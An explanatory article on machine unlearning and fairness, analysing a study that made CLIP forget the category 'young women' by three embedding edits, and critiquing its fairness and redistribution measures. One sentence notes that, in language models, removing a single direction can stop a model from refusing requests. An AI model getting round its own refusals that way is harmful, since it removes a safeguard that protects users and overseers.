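# Machine unlearning and fairness: forgetting a group, keeping accuracy and treating groups equally

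## What it means to remove a group from a trained model

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or a certain concept. The data to remove are called the forget set, and the data to keep are called the retain set. Early work dealt with individual records, such as one person's photographs or bank history. But the forget set can also be a whole demographic group, or consist mostly of people from one group, which makes fairness a concern. Developers then want the model to forget completely, stay accurate on the retain set, and treat groups equally. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of making an image model forget young women, and none met all three aims.

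The usual motive for unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (European Union, 2016) gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data, for instance after they withdraw consent, with exceptions for purposes such as free expression and scientific research. Deleting the stored file may not be enough, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, according to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators. Under the same opinion, a regulator who finds unlawful processing may order the developer to erase the dataset or even the model.

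### Retraining as the reference

The straightforward way to remove data is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. The new model was never trained on the forget set, so researchers treat it as the reference for what unlearning should produce. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model U to have the same probability distribution as A(D∖F), where A is the training procedure, D is the full training data and F is the forget set. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Two runs that start from different random weights, or go through the data in a different order, produce slightly different models.

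Retraining after every request takes a lot of computation. For large language models, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe it as generally infeasible, both because of the amount of data and because outside auditors cannot get access to it. Some exact methods reduce the retraining needed by preparing for deletion in advance. SISA, for example, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the developer stores the model's state after every slice. The models make predictions by voting. When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the shard and slice that hold the record, returns to the state stored before that slice, and retrains from there without the record. According to *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), keeping the model in a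 form that allows this places demands on storage, training or architecture. SISA also does not help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Approximate unlearning edits the existing model and tries to land close to the retrained one. Gradient ascent, for example, runs training in reverse on the forget set, adjusting the weights so that the model's error on those records goes up. A common way to make "close" precise borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result may reveal about any one record. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining if, for every set R of possible models,

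Pr(U ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D∖F) ∈ R) + δ,

and the same inequality holds with U and A(D∖F) exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that retraining produces 20% of the time must come out of unlearning between about 18% and 22% of the time. Only some approximate methods come with a proof of this kind. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, point out that the proofs generally need simple, convex training objectives, and that many methods which apply to a wider range of models have no formal guarantee at all.

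### Three tasks under one name

A request to make a model "forget women" could mean at least three things, and researchers have called all of them unlearning.

Record deletion removes the training influence of particular people's data. Suppose a bank has trained a credit model on 10,000 customers, and 500 of them, including 400 women, ask for deletion. The bank then has a skewed forget set, meaning that most of it comes from one demographic group. The bank does not want the model to become worse at assessing women. It succeeds if the updated model matches one retrained on the other 9,500 customers. Oesterling and colleagues studied this task and also required the model to stay fair between groups after the deletion. Record deletion is also the task closest to the law, because Article 17 of the GDPR gives a person a right over data "concerning him or her" but no right to have a category of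 people removed from a model.

Category suppression stops a model from assigning a group's label, and it does not require deleting any training data. This can be done in CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP converts each image or piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers whose size is the same for both (512 or 768 numbers in the versions that Haruna and colleagues tested). Its training pulls the embeddings of images and their captions together. Developers compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. This equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of each list's length as a vector. A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

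CLIP can be used as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no further training. The developer writes a label for each category, such as "a photo of a young woman", and computes its embedding. Each image gets the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Haruna and colleagues built such a classifier with four labels, for young women, young men, old women and old men. If a developer removes "young woman" from the list, every photograph of a young woman receives one of the other three labels. CLIP's weights and the photographs' embeddings do not change. Category suppression succeeds if the model no longer assigns the removed label and still labels everybody else correctly.

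Attribute erasure changes the embeddings themselves. A company might want to sort portraits by facial expression while preventing any later program from inferring a person's gender from the embedding. Gender is a protected attribute, a trait that, like age or ethnicity, should not drive a model's decisions. Whether erasure has succeeded depends on which programs the company wants to stop. The usual mathematical standard is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can tell the groups apart better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. A linear predictor multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Convex losses are a family of penalties for wrong predictions that includes those developers ordinarily use for linear models. If 60% of the portraits show women, the best constant guess gives every portrait a 60% chance of showing a woman. After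 successful erasure, no linear predictor improves on that, but a non-linear one still might. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give the same caution about concept erasure in general in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They write that its guarantees may hold only against a chosen class of predictors and do not by themselves require a match with any retrained model.

Researchers disagree about which of these tasks to call unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues would call record deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, starting from some examples of it. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose nearly the opposite. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified set of data, with retraining as the baseline, and use words such as suppression, editing or alignment for the rest. By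 their definition, taking a label away from CLIP is output control, because the influence of the training data remains in the weights. Both teams want anyone who claims that a model has forgotten something to specify the reference against which to check the claim.

### The three aims and their measures

Two of the aims are simple to measure. Forget accuracy is the model's accuracy on the forgotten group or data after unlearning. Retain accuracy is its accuracy on what the developer meant to keep. Haruna and colleagues compute retain accuracy as a plain average over the kept groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

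Equal treatment is harder to define because there are several competing measures of it. Demographic parity holds if each group receives a given prediction at the same rate. Equal accuracy holds if the model is right equally often in each group. A model can satisfy one of these measures and fall far short of the other. For example, suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A, 60 of whom would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, 30 of whom would repay. The table compares three lending rules. Within each group, every rule approves applicants who would repay before any who would not.

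| Lending rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Correct decisions in A | Correct decisions in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 60 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Approve 60 in each group | 60 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| Approve 45 in each group | 45 | 45 | 85 | 85 |

A lender who makes no mistakes is equally accurate for both groups but violates demographic parity by 30 percentage points. Approving 60 applicants in each group restores parity, but 30 people in group B then get loans they cannot repay, which creates a 30-point difference in accuracy. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto give the general rule that a classifier usually cannot satisfy more than one such criterion at a time unless the groups have equal base rates (here, equal shares of people who would repay). The last row of the table is an exception that satisfies both measures, with 15 wrong decisions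 in each group. The mistakes are of different kinds, though, because the lender refuses people in group A who would have repaid and lends to people in group B who will not.

The 45-each rule fails equalized odds, the criterion Oesterling and colleagues focus on. Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay and, separately, among people who would not. Under the 45-each rule, 75% of the applicants in group A who would repay get a loan, compared with 100% of those in group B.

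For models that sort people into groups, the more common measure is the accuracy gap, the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy. The retained-group gap is the same measure computed only over the groups the developer kept. Haruna and colleagues call their measure a demographic parity gap, but their formula compares how often each group receives its own correct label, so it is an accuracy gap. They also introduce a redistribution score, the average size of the accuracy change, up or down, across the retained groups.

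Suppose three kept groups of equal size have accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% before unlearning and 90%, 60% and 60% afterwards. Retain accuracy stays at 70%, but the retained-group gap grows from 20 points to 30. The redistribution score is 6.7 points, the average of changes of 10, 10 and 0. This score doesn't reflect the direction of the changes, so it would be the same if the second group had gained 10 points instead of losing them.

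### When low forget accuracy is the goal

The purpose of category suppression is low forget accuracy. If the classifier still labels 64% of young women "young woman", the label is still in use. But a forget accuracy of zero shows little more than that the label is no longer in use. Random guessing among four labels would be right 25% of the time, and a classifier scores zero only because the correct label is no longer available. Its embeddings may separate young women from everyone else as well as before.

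Record deletion is different, because most useful models are right about people whose data they never had. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of simple shapes, from which a developer deletes two circles and a star. The retrained model still classifies the deleted circles correctly because many other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars are left. Unlearning should therefore produce a model that classifies the deleted circles correctly and the deleted star incorrectly.

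How far accuracy should fall depends on how much the model relied on each record. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a memorization score, which is the probability that the model predicts a record's given label when the record is in the training data, minus the probability when it is not. A photograph of a cat with the wrong label "chair" has a high score, because only a model trained on that photograph would call it a chair. A typical photograph of a cat has a score near zero. If the forget set contains only typical records, it may be right to leave the model almost unchanged after a deletion request.

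Suppose a model labels 97% of the forget set correctly and the retrained model labels 93% correctly. The target for unlearning is then 93%. A method that pushes forget accuracy down to 10% misses the target by 83 points, compared with 4 points for a method that does nothing. Yoon and colleagues find the same error in the evaluation of language models, where researchers often count any failure to produce the deleted answer as success. A model that refuses every question will do very well on such a test, even though it behaves nothing like the retrained model.

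For record deletion, researchers often add a membership inference test, which tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. The test relies on models' tendency to make more confident predictions about records they were trained on. After a successful deletion, it should do no better on the deleted records than it does against the retrained model. Forcing accuracy on those records far below the retrained model's can make them easier to identify, since an unusually high error rate also stands out. The test is of little use for category suppression, because a model can pass on every record in the forget set and still have the whole concept, learned from other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this problem in the case of dangerous behaviours.

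Not everyone accepts the retrained model as the right standard, even for deleting records. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes "fake unlearning" in classifiers that return a set of plausible labels for each input. Even after full retraining, the correct label of a deleted record can still be in that set. Whether this is a failure depends on what the person who asked for deletion wanted. Retraining removes their data from the training process, but it cannot guarantee that the model will be unable to infer anything about them. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that even perfect retraining does not satisfy some privacy-oriented definitions of deletion.

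Deleting every record of a group brings the tasks of removing records and removing a concept closer together, because both then have the same reference in Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, a model trained without any examples of the group. In their drawing of the shapes, they assume that this model would be wrong about every example of the missing concept. That assumption looks doubtful for demographic groups. A model trained on young men, old men and old women has learned from many young faces and many women's faces, so it may be tolerably accurate on young women without having been trained on any. The retrained model's forget accuracy could therefore be far above zero, and finding out how far requires an experiment that includes that model.

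## CLIP made to forget young women

Demographic groups overlap in appearance, so making a model forget one group can also change how it treats the others. Haruna and colleagues call this side effect bias redistribution. They count it as occurring when unlearning raises or lowers the model's accuracy on a remaining group by more than 2 percentage points.

The experiments used three versions of CLIP as OpenAI released them: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. All three are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches together. The number in each name is the width of a patch in pixels, and L marks a larger network than B.

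The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity pictures, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The team sorted the 19,962 photographs in the official test set by two attributes, "Young" and "Male", which gave 10,331 young women, 4,783 young men, 2,932 old men and 1,916 old women. "Old" means only that CelebA does not mark the person as young, so these groups probably include many middle-aged people. The team chose young women as the group to forget because it is the largest and every model labelled at least 97% of its members correctly.

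The forget set consists of test photographs of young women, so the experiment removes no training records. None of the three methods changes CLIP's weights. Prompt Erasure and Prompt Reweighting edit the labels' embeddings, so they are forms of category suppression. Refusal Vector also edits the photographs' embeddings, which brings it closer to attribute erasure.

### The three methods

Prompt Erasure replaces the embedding of the "young woman" label, w_t, with zeros:

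w_t ← 0.

A list of zeros scores 0 against every photograph. The other labels score above 0 for ordinary photographs of faces, so one of them always gets the highest score, just as if the developer had deleted "young woman" from the list of labels. Researchers already use a similar trick as a simple baseline for classifiers with fixed categories. For example, one comparison method in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) ignores the classifier's score for the forgotten category. The table shows what Prompt Erasure does to two invented photographs.

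| Photograph of | Similarity to "young woman" | "old woman" | "young man" | "old man" | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a young woman | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | young woman | old woman |
| an old woman | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 | young woman | old woman |

Both photographs end up with the label "old woman". The young woman loses a correct label, and the old woman gains one.

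Prompt Reweighting also sets w_t to zero, but first it mixes some of w_t into each remaining label k:

w_k ← normalize(w_k + α · s_k · w_t), where s_k = exp(cos(w_t, w_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(w_t, w_j)/τ).

"Normalize" means dividing the list by its length, so that its length becomes 1. The sum runs over the three remaining labels, which makes the shares s_k add up to 1. The team set the overall strength, α, to 1 and τ to 0.07. A small τ gives the most similar label a much larger share. If the three labels had similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 to "young woman", their shares would be about 58%, 28% and 14%. The "old woman" label would then point partly towards "young woman", and CLIP would match more photographs of young women to it.

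Haruna and colleagues liken Prompt Erasure to gradient ascent and Prompt Reweighting to further training on the retain set. The comparison is loose because gradient ascent and further training both change a model's weights.

Refusal Vector starts from the average embedding of the forget set's photographs, μ_f, and the average for the retain set, μ_r. It takes the direction from one average to the other and removes that direction from every photograph's embedding φ:

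v = normalize(μ_f − μ_r), φ ← normalize(φ − (φ·v)v).

The value φ·v measures how far the photograph's embedding extends along v. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), and v were (1, 0, 0). Removing the part along v would leave (0, 0.64, 0.48), and rescaling to length 1 would give (0, 0.8, 0.6). The team applied the same operation to the four labels. The method's name comes from research on language models, where removing a single direction can stop a model from refusing requests.

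Unlike the other two methods, Refusal Vector leaves "young woman" on the list of labels, and nothing in the formula prevents CLIP from choosing it. The direction v also isn't specific to young women. Men make up 80% of the photographs in the retain set, so if the team averaged over photographs, much of v probably separates women from men in general.

### What happened to each group

These are the results for ViT-B/32. The parity gap is the accuracy gap across all four groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

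| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Parity gap | Redistribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.76% | 54.54% | 0.730 | n/a |
| Prompt Erasure | 0% | 78.57% | 0.970 | 24.03 |
| Prompt Reweighting | 0% | 82.75% | 0.958 | 37.62 |
| Refusal Vector | 64.30% | 33.14% | 0.534 | 21.47 |

Prompt Erasure and Prompt Reweighting removed the label completely and raised retain accuracy by more than 20 points, but the parity gap grew. The gap is still calculated with young women included, and their accuracy is now zero, so it is always large when forgetting succeeds and another group does well. Refusal Vector narrowed the gap, but the model still labelled 64% of young women "young woman", and retain accuracy fell to 33%, 8 points above random guessing.

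The changes for each kept group, in percentage points, explain more than the averages do.

| Method | Model | Young men | Old women | Old men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Erasure | ViT-B/32 | +0.88 | +71.19 | +0.03 |
| | ViT-B/16 | +0.73 | +65.81 | 0.00 |
| | ViT-L/14 | +0.61 | +61.12 | 0.00 |
| Prompt Reweighting | ViT-B/32 | −14.11 | +69.99 | +28.75 |
| | ViT-B/16 | −25.90 | +59.76 | +27.08 |
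| | ViT-L/14 | −18.98 | +59.60 | +19.75 |
| Refusal Vector | ViT-B/32 | −29.86 | +0.10 | −34.45 |
| | ViT-B/16 | −28.37 | +4.49 | −37.79 |
| | ViT-L/14 | −38.51 | +15.66 | −40.96 |

Almost all of Prompt Erasure's effect is on old women. The original ViT-B/32 labelled only about 26% of them correctly (its 98.76% accuracy on young women minus its gap of 73 points). After erasure, it labelled 97% of them correctly. Prompt Erasure can only change the labels of photographs that the model had labelled "young woman", so the original model must have given that wrong label to about 1,360 of the 1,916 photographs of old women.

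Old women's accuracy rose because the model stopped labelling them as young. Haruna and colleagues describe this as a transfer of accuracy from young women to old women, which can mislead because the loss and the gain concern different photographs. The published accuracies do not show which wrong labels the young women's photographs received. The evidence for that is one example face and a two-dimensional plot of 500 photographs per group, and Haruna and colleagues interpret both as showing a shift towards "old woman".

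The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), had already shown how much a CLIP classifier depends on its list of labels. The OpenAI researchers gave the model 10,000 photographs of faces and a list of labels that included crimes and animals alongside race and gender. The model put 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 into the crime and animal categories, and 4.3% after the researchers added the label "child". Prompt Erasure removes a label instead, and photographs again move to the closest remaining label.

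CLIP's embeddings may contain information about age despite the low starting accuracy for old women. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz et al., 2026) reports a comparable problem in classifying gender from photographs of the eyes alone. ViT-L/14 was right about 99% of men but only 55% of women. Moving the cut-off between the two answers to a value chosen on separate photographs raised accuracy on women to 88% and lowered accuracy on men to 83%, with no change to the embeddings. A similar correction between "young woman" and "old woman" might raise old women's accuracy without taking away any group's label, so it would be a useful comparison for Prompt Erasure.

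Refusal Vector mainly hurt men. Old women's accuracy hardly moved on ViT-B/32 and rose by almost 16 points on ViT-L/14, although the paper describes the method as degrading all groups uniformly. This pattern makes sense if v mostly separates women from men, since removing v would then remove part of what identifies a photograph as showing a man.

*Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that projecting one concept out of an embedding disturbs others. Part of the disturbance comes from rescaling. In the three-number example above, normalizing multiplies the remaining numbers by 1.25, and any difference in similarity that depends on those numbers grows by the same factor. But rescaling a photograph's embedding cannot change its label, because it multiplies all four similarities equally. The rest of the disturbance arises when the removed direction overlaps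 with the remaining concepts. This can raise or lower similarities and so change labels, and the gender and age labels probably do overlap with v.

### Whether the other models agree

ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 show the same main pattern as ViT-B/32. Both label edits bring forget accuracy to zero, raise old women's accuracy by about 60 points or more, and widen the parity gap to 0.90 or above. Refusal Vector leaves forget accuracy at 68% on ViT-B/16 and 71% on ViT-L/14, lowers retain accuracy to 37% and 38%, and narrows the gap to 0.52 on both.

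The ranking of the methods is less stable. Prompt Reweighting has the best retain accuracy only on ViT-B/32. Prompt Erasure is slightly ahead on the other two models, with 79.3% against 77.4% on ViT-B/16 and 80.3% against 79.8% on ViT-L/14.

Refusal Vector's redistribution score is also the lowest of any method only on ViT-B/32. It scores 23.55 on ViT-B/16 and 31.71 on ViT-L/14, compared with 22.18 and 20.57 for Prompt Erasure. On those two of the three models, Prompt Erasure forgets completely and also has the lowest score, which undercuts the paper's statement that more complete forgetting produces more redistribution "across all methods and model scales". The two methods' scores are close on ViT-B/32, but almost all of Prompt Erasure's 24.03 comes from old women's gain, while almost all of Refusal Vector's 21.47 comes from men's losses.

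### Why the effect falls on old women

Haruna and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the groups lie in CLIP's embedding space. They averaged the ViT-B/32 embeddings of each group's photographs and found that groups of the same gender were closer together than groups of the same age. The cosine similarity was 0.945 between young and old women and 0.935 between young and old men, but only 0.885 between young women and young men and 0.878 between old women and old men. When the "young woman" label disappears, they argue, its photographs go to the nearest remaining group, old women.

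The distance between average photographs is only indirect evidence, because the classifier compares photographs with labels, not with each other. It labels a young woman's photograph "old woman" rather than "young man" if the photograph is closer to the words "old woman". A table of the labels young women received under each method would test the explanation directly.

Errors in CelebA's attributes may also exaggerate the difference between gender and age. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label 1,000 of its photographs independently. They disagreed about "Young" for 169 photographs and about "Male" for 23. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, CelebA's own values for the two copies differed for "Young" in 190 pairs and for "Male" in 12. If some women are in the wrong age group, each group's average includes women who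 belong in the other, which brings the averages for young and old women closer together. Errors about gender are too rare to do the same for women and men. Nobody has measured how much of the difference between 0.945 and 0.885 this accounts for.

Other studies support the idea that CLIP represents gender clearly. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues found that, given whole faces and no further training, ViT-B/16 identified gender correctly 94.1% of the time and ViT-L/14 95.5%. On another set of faces, Radford and colleagues reported 96% to 97% for gender but only 54% to 57% for age. The gender and age results are not directly comparable, because the gender test had two possible answers and the age test had nine. Age is also hard to identify in that set, since a model trained specifically on it reached only about 60%.

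The paper also attributes the arrangement of the groups to CLIP's training data, because all three models showed the same pattern of accuracy changes. But the three models share a developer and a general design as well as a training set, so their agreement doesn't show that the data is the cause. Evidence from a model with different training data is more informative. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of images and captions, to name people's occupations. The model's answers differed significantly by gender in 19 of 42 occupations, but by age in only 7.

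They then neutralised a few attention heads, small components of the network that combine information from different parts of an image. Neutralising four heads slightly reduced the gender differences without lowering accuracy, but the effects on age were weaker and less consistent. This suggests that gender is prominent in CLIP models beyond OpenAI's own, though occupation labels are a different test from age and gender labels. Yasser and colleagues also found that neutralising a head that favours one value of an attribute could bias predictions towards another value of the same attribute, an effect that resembles redistribution.

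### The authors' conclusion and advice

Haruna and colleagues conclude that their methods miss the three aims because of a fundamental trade-off that comes from CLIP's embedding space, not from the methods' design. Their results do show that the methods miss these aims, if one accepts their measures of fairness, but the explanation is much too broad for an experiment with three simple edits to support. They also argue from geometry that projection cannot forget perfectly here, but this depends on what exactly a method has to erase.

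Results on objects suggest that the choice of direction matters a great deal. *Erasing CLIP Memories* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) suppresses the directions of the forgotten labels' own text embeddings, whereas Refusal Vector uses a difference between average photographs. It also adds a term that keeps the remaining labels close to where they were. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of varied objects and scenes, forget accuracy in ViT-B/32 fell from 83.8% to 0%, while retain accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.4%. On photographs of dog breeds, forget accuracy also reached 0%, but retain accuracy fell from 60.2% to 50.3%. Projection can therefore remove a label completely, but it seems to reduce retain accuracy more when the kept categories resemble the forgotten ones. The paper did not test demographic groups, whose labels resemble each other closely.

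Haruna and colleagues recommend several precautions that take little effort. Developers should report accuracy for every group, since an average can hide large losses, and publish a redistribution score alongside forget and retain accuracy. They should also check how similar the groups' embeddings are before unlearning anything.

Their advice on choosing a method is weaker. Where the law requires complete forgetting, they prefer Prompt Erasure to Prompt Reweighting because its redistribution score is lower. But Prompt Erasure doesn't delete anyone's data, and anyone who has the model can restore the label by typing it in again, so it probably would not satisfy a request for erasure under the GDPR. Where fairness matters most, they recommend Refusal Vector for its smaller parity gap. Few developers would want that smaller gap on ViT-B/32, because accuracy falls for three of the four groups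 and rises by only 0.1 points for the fourth.

### Limits of the experiment

The experiment has no retrained model as a reference. Mishra and colleagues consider one inapplicable because their methods involve no retraining, but a reference is useful for testing any method. Retraining would be difficult, though, because the original training data are unavailable, as they note, and Radford and colleagues needed 256 graphics processors for 12 days to train their largest vision transformer.

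Researchers routinely compare a smaller model that has unlearned some data with one retrained without that data. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* reports that a small network retrained without one of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images, scored 90.7% on the other nine, up from 89.6%. Some gain on the kept categories is therefore normal when a category is removed. Without a retrained CLIP, nobody can tell how much of the 24-point gain from Prompt Erasure is normal.

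Haruna and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested no method that retrains or fine-tunes the model, and redistribution might differ under these more common unlearning techniques. They used one dataset and one target group, which was the largest and best recognised. Forgetting a minority such as old women could have quite different effects. The two yes-or-no attributes also describe age and gender only coarsely.

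The results may also depend on how the labels were worded, because the team tried only one phrase per group. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues found that most of ten wordings for gender worked well on whole faces, but on photographs of eyes, some wordings brought one CLIP model's accuracy on women below 30%. Age classification may be sensitive to wording too, and "an old woman" is an odd description of a 45-year-old actress. A label such as "a middle-aged woman" might have given the original model a much better score on that group and left Prompt Erasure less to change.

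## How the measures shape the CLIP result

Some of the conflict between forgetting, accuracy and fairness comes from how Haruna and colleagues calculate fairness, and it would appear with any model and any method. They attribute the conflict to how CLIP arranges its embeddings.

### Why complete forgetting widens the gap

The study's parity gap is the largest difference in accuracy between any two of the four groups, and young women remain one of the four after the model has forgotten them. The best-served kept group is at least as accurate as the average kept group. The gap is at least the difference between that best group and young women. It follows that

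gap ≥ retain accuracy − forget accuracy.

Prompt Reweighting on ViT-B/32 has a forget accuracy of 0% and a retain accuracy of 82.75%, so its gap cannot be below 0.8275. The same limit applies to any other method with the same two accuracies, including retraining from scratch. A method with a perfect forget accuracy of 0% and a perfect retain accuracy of 100% would have a gap of 1, the worst possible value.

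The same problem arises with ordinary image classifiers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) retrained a network without one of the ten categories in CIFAR-10. It scored 0% on the missing category and 94.74% on the other nine. The CLIP study's formula would give this network a gap of at least 0.947, even though it is the reference that unlearning methods try to match.

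When forget accuracy is zero, the gap equals the highest accuracy among the kept groups. Prompt Erasure has a gap of 0.970 because CLIP then labels 97% of old women correctly. A classifier that guessed at random among the three remaining labels would have a gap of about 0.33, so it would look fairer than all three methods.

Using demographic parity in the proper sense would not help. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that even a perfect classifier generally violates it. In the CLIP experiment, the correct label is the group itself, so parity would require the model to give each label equally often to every group, which would make the labels useless. Equal accuracy suits this task better. The problem is that the experiment keeps a group in the comparison after making its correct answer impossible. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026), a benchmark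 for models that take both images and text, avoids this by measuring fairness on people the model has never seen, separately from the forget set.

### The accuracy of each group

The paper gives the change in each group's accuracy but not the accuracies themselves. For ViT-B/32, a reader can work them out from the published table:

1. Young women had the highest original accuracy, 98.76%, and the gap was 72.98 points. The lowest group therefore had 25.78%.
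2. That group is old women. They gained 71.19 points under Prompt Erasure, so they started at 28.81% or less. The three kept groups averaged 54.54%, so their accuracies add up to 163.62. If a different group had been at 25.78%, the third group would have needed more than 109%.
3. Under Refusal Vector, young women are still the highest group, at 64.30%. (If either group of men were higher, the other would be so low that the gap would exceed the published 53.35 points.) The lowest group therefore has 10.95%.
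4. That group is old men. They had lost 34.45 points, so they started at 45.40%. If it were young men instead, old men would have started at about 97%, and their gain of 28.75 points under Prompt Reweighting would have taken them past 100%.
5. Young men account for the rest of the original total: 163.62 − 25.78 − 45.40 = 92.44%.

The other rows of this table come from adding the published changes. All the table's figures are calculated from the paper's table, and they match the published retain accuracies and parity gaps to within rounding.

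| Method | Young men | Old women | Old men | Retained-group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.44% | 25.78% | 45.40% | 66.7 points |
| Prompt Erasure | 93.32% | 96.97% | 45.43% | 51.5 points |
| Prompt Reweighting | 78.33% | 95.77% | 74.15% | 21.6 points |
| Refusal Vector | 62.58% | 25.88% | 10.95% | 51.6 points |

All three methods narrow the gap among the retained groups, and they do so on the other two models as well. On ViT-B/16 the gap falls from 56.4 points to 41.9 with Prompt Erasure, 29.3 with Prompt Reweighting and 41.9 with Refusal Vector. On ViT-L/14 it falls from 46.2 points to 37.8, 32.4 and 33.3, respectively. Prompt Reweighting leaves the narrowest gap on every model, although Haruna and colleagues describe its redistribution as the most severe.

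A narrower gap is not always an improvement. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls it "levelling down" when a developer achieves fairness by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst. For example, Refusal Vector narrows the retained-group gap on ViT-B/32 by about as much as Prompt Erasure does, but lowers accuracy by 30 points for young men and 34 for old men. The lower accuracy on young women is deliberate, since the aim was to forget them, but the men's losses serve no purpose.

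Instead of equalising groups, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of performance that every group must reach. Applied to the kept groups, this idea distinguishes the methods better than the gap does. The lowest accuracy among the kept groups is 25.8% in the original model, 45.4% under Prompt Erasure, 74.2% under Prompt Reweighting and 11.0% under Refusal Vector.

### Gains that count as harm

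The 71-point change for old women under Prompt Erasure is a gain, because CLIP stopped labelling them as young. Prompt Erasure removes only the label "young woman", which was wrong for everyone in the kept groups, so it cannot lower any kept group's accuracy.

For Prompt Erasure, the redistribution score therefore equals the rise in retain accuracy. Both are 24.03 points on ViT-B/32, 22.18 on ViT-B/16 and 20.57 on ViT-L/14. Haruna and colleagues count the same improvement as both better accuracy and bias. The next table splits the ViT-B/32 scores into the parts that come from gains and from losses.

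| Method | Redistribution score | From gains | From losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Erasure | 24.03 | 24.03 | 0 |
| Prompt Reweighting | 37.62 | 32.91 | 4.70 |
| Refusal Vector | 21.47 | 0.03 | 21.44 |

Refusal Vector has the best score of the three methods but by far the largest losses. If the score counted only losses, Prompt Erasure would rank first and Refusal Vector last on all three models.

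Counting gains as well can make sense, because a developer may want unlearning to leave everyone else's results unchanged, and even an unexpected gain is a side effect. But retraining also changes accuracy on the kept groups, so a retrained model is the sensible baseline for this purpose. The redistribution score instead uses the original model, including its mistakes, as the baseline.

Haruna and colleagues also plot this score against forget accuracy while varying the strength of Refusal Vector, λ, from 0 to 3. Forgetting is greatest at λ = 1, and beyond that the model moves back towards its original behaviour. This reversal, which they call paradoxical, follows from the formula if λ applies to photographs and labels alike. The method then subtracts λ times the part of each embedding that lies along the direction v, which removes that part at λ = 1 and reverses its sign at λ = 2. Because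 the sign changes in every embedding, the similarities between photographs and labels at λ = 2 are the same as at λ = 0. For the same reason, λ = 1.5 gives the same labels as λ = 0.5. The curve would turn back for any set of embeddings, so the turn is not evidence about how CLIP arranges demographic groups.

### What young women lose

The retained-group gap also has a serious weakness, because it leaves out young women, who appear in more than half of the test photographs (10,331 of 19,962). After either label edit, CLIP mislabels every one of those photographs. Weighted by group size, accuracy over the whole test set falls from about 82% to 38% under Prompt Erasure and 39% under Prompt Reweighting. Refusal Vector, which forgets less, leaves it at 52%. A method with a forget accuracy of zero can reach at most 48%, because the other groups make up only 48% of the photographs.

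The remaining labels may also become less reliable. Suppose that under Prompt Erasure CLIP calls all the young women "old woman". More than 12,000 photographs would then carry that label, and only about 15% of them would show an old woman, even though CLIP labels 97% of old women correctly. A group's accuracy doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on how CLIP labels that group's own photographs.

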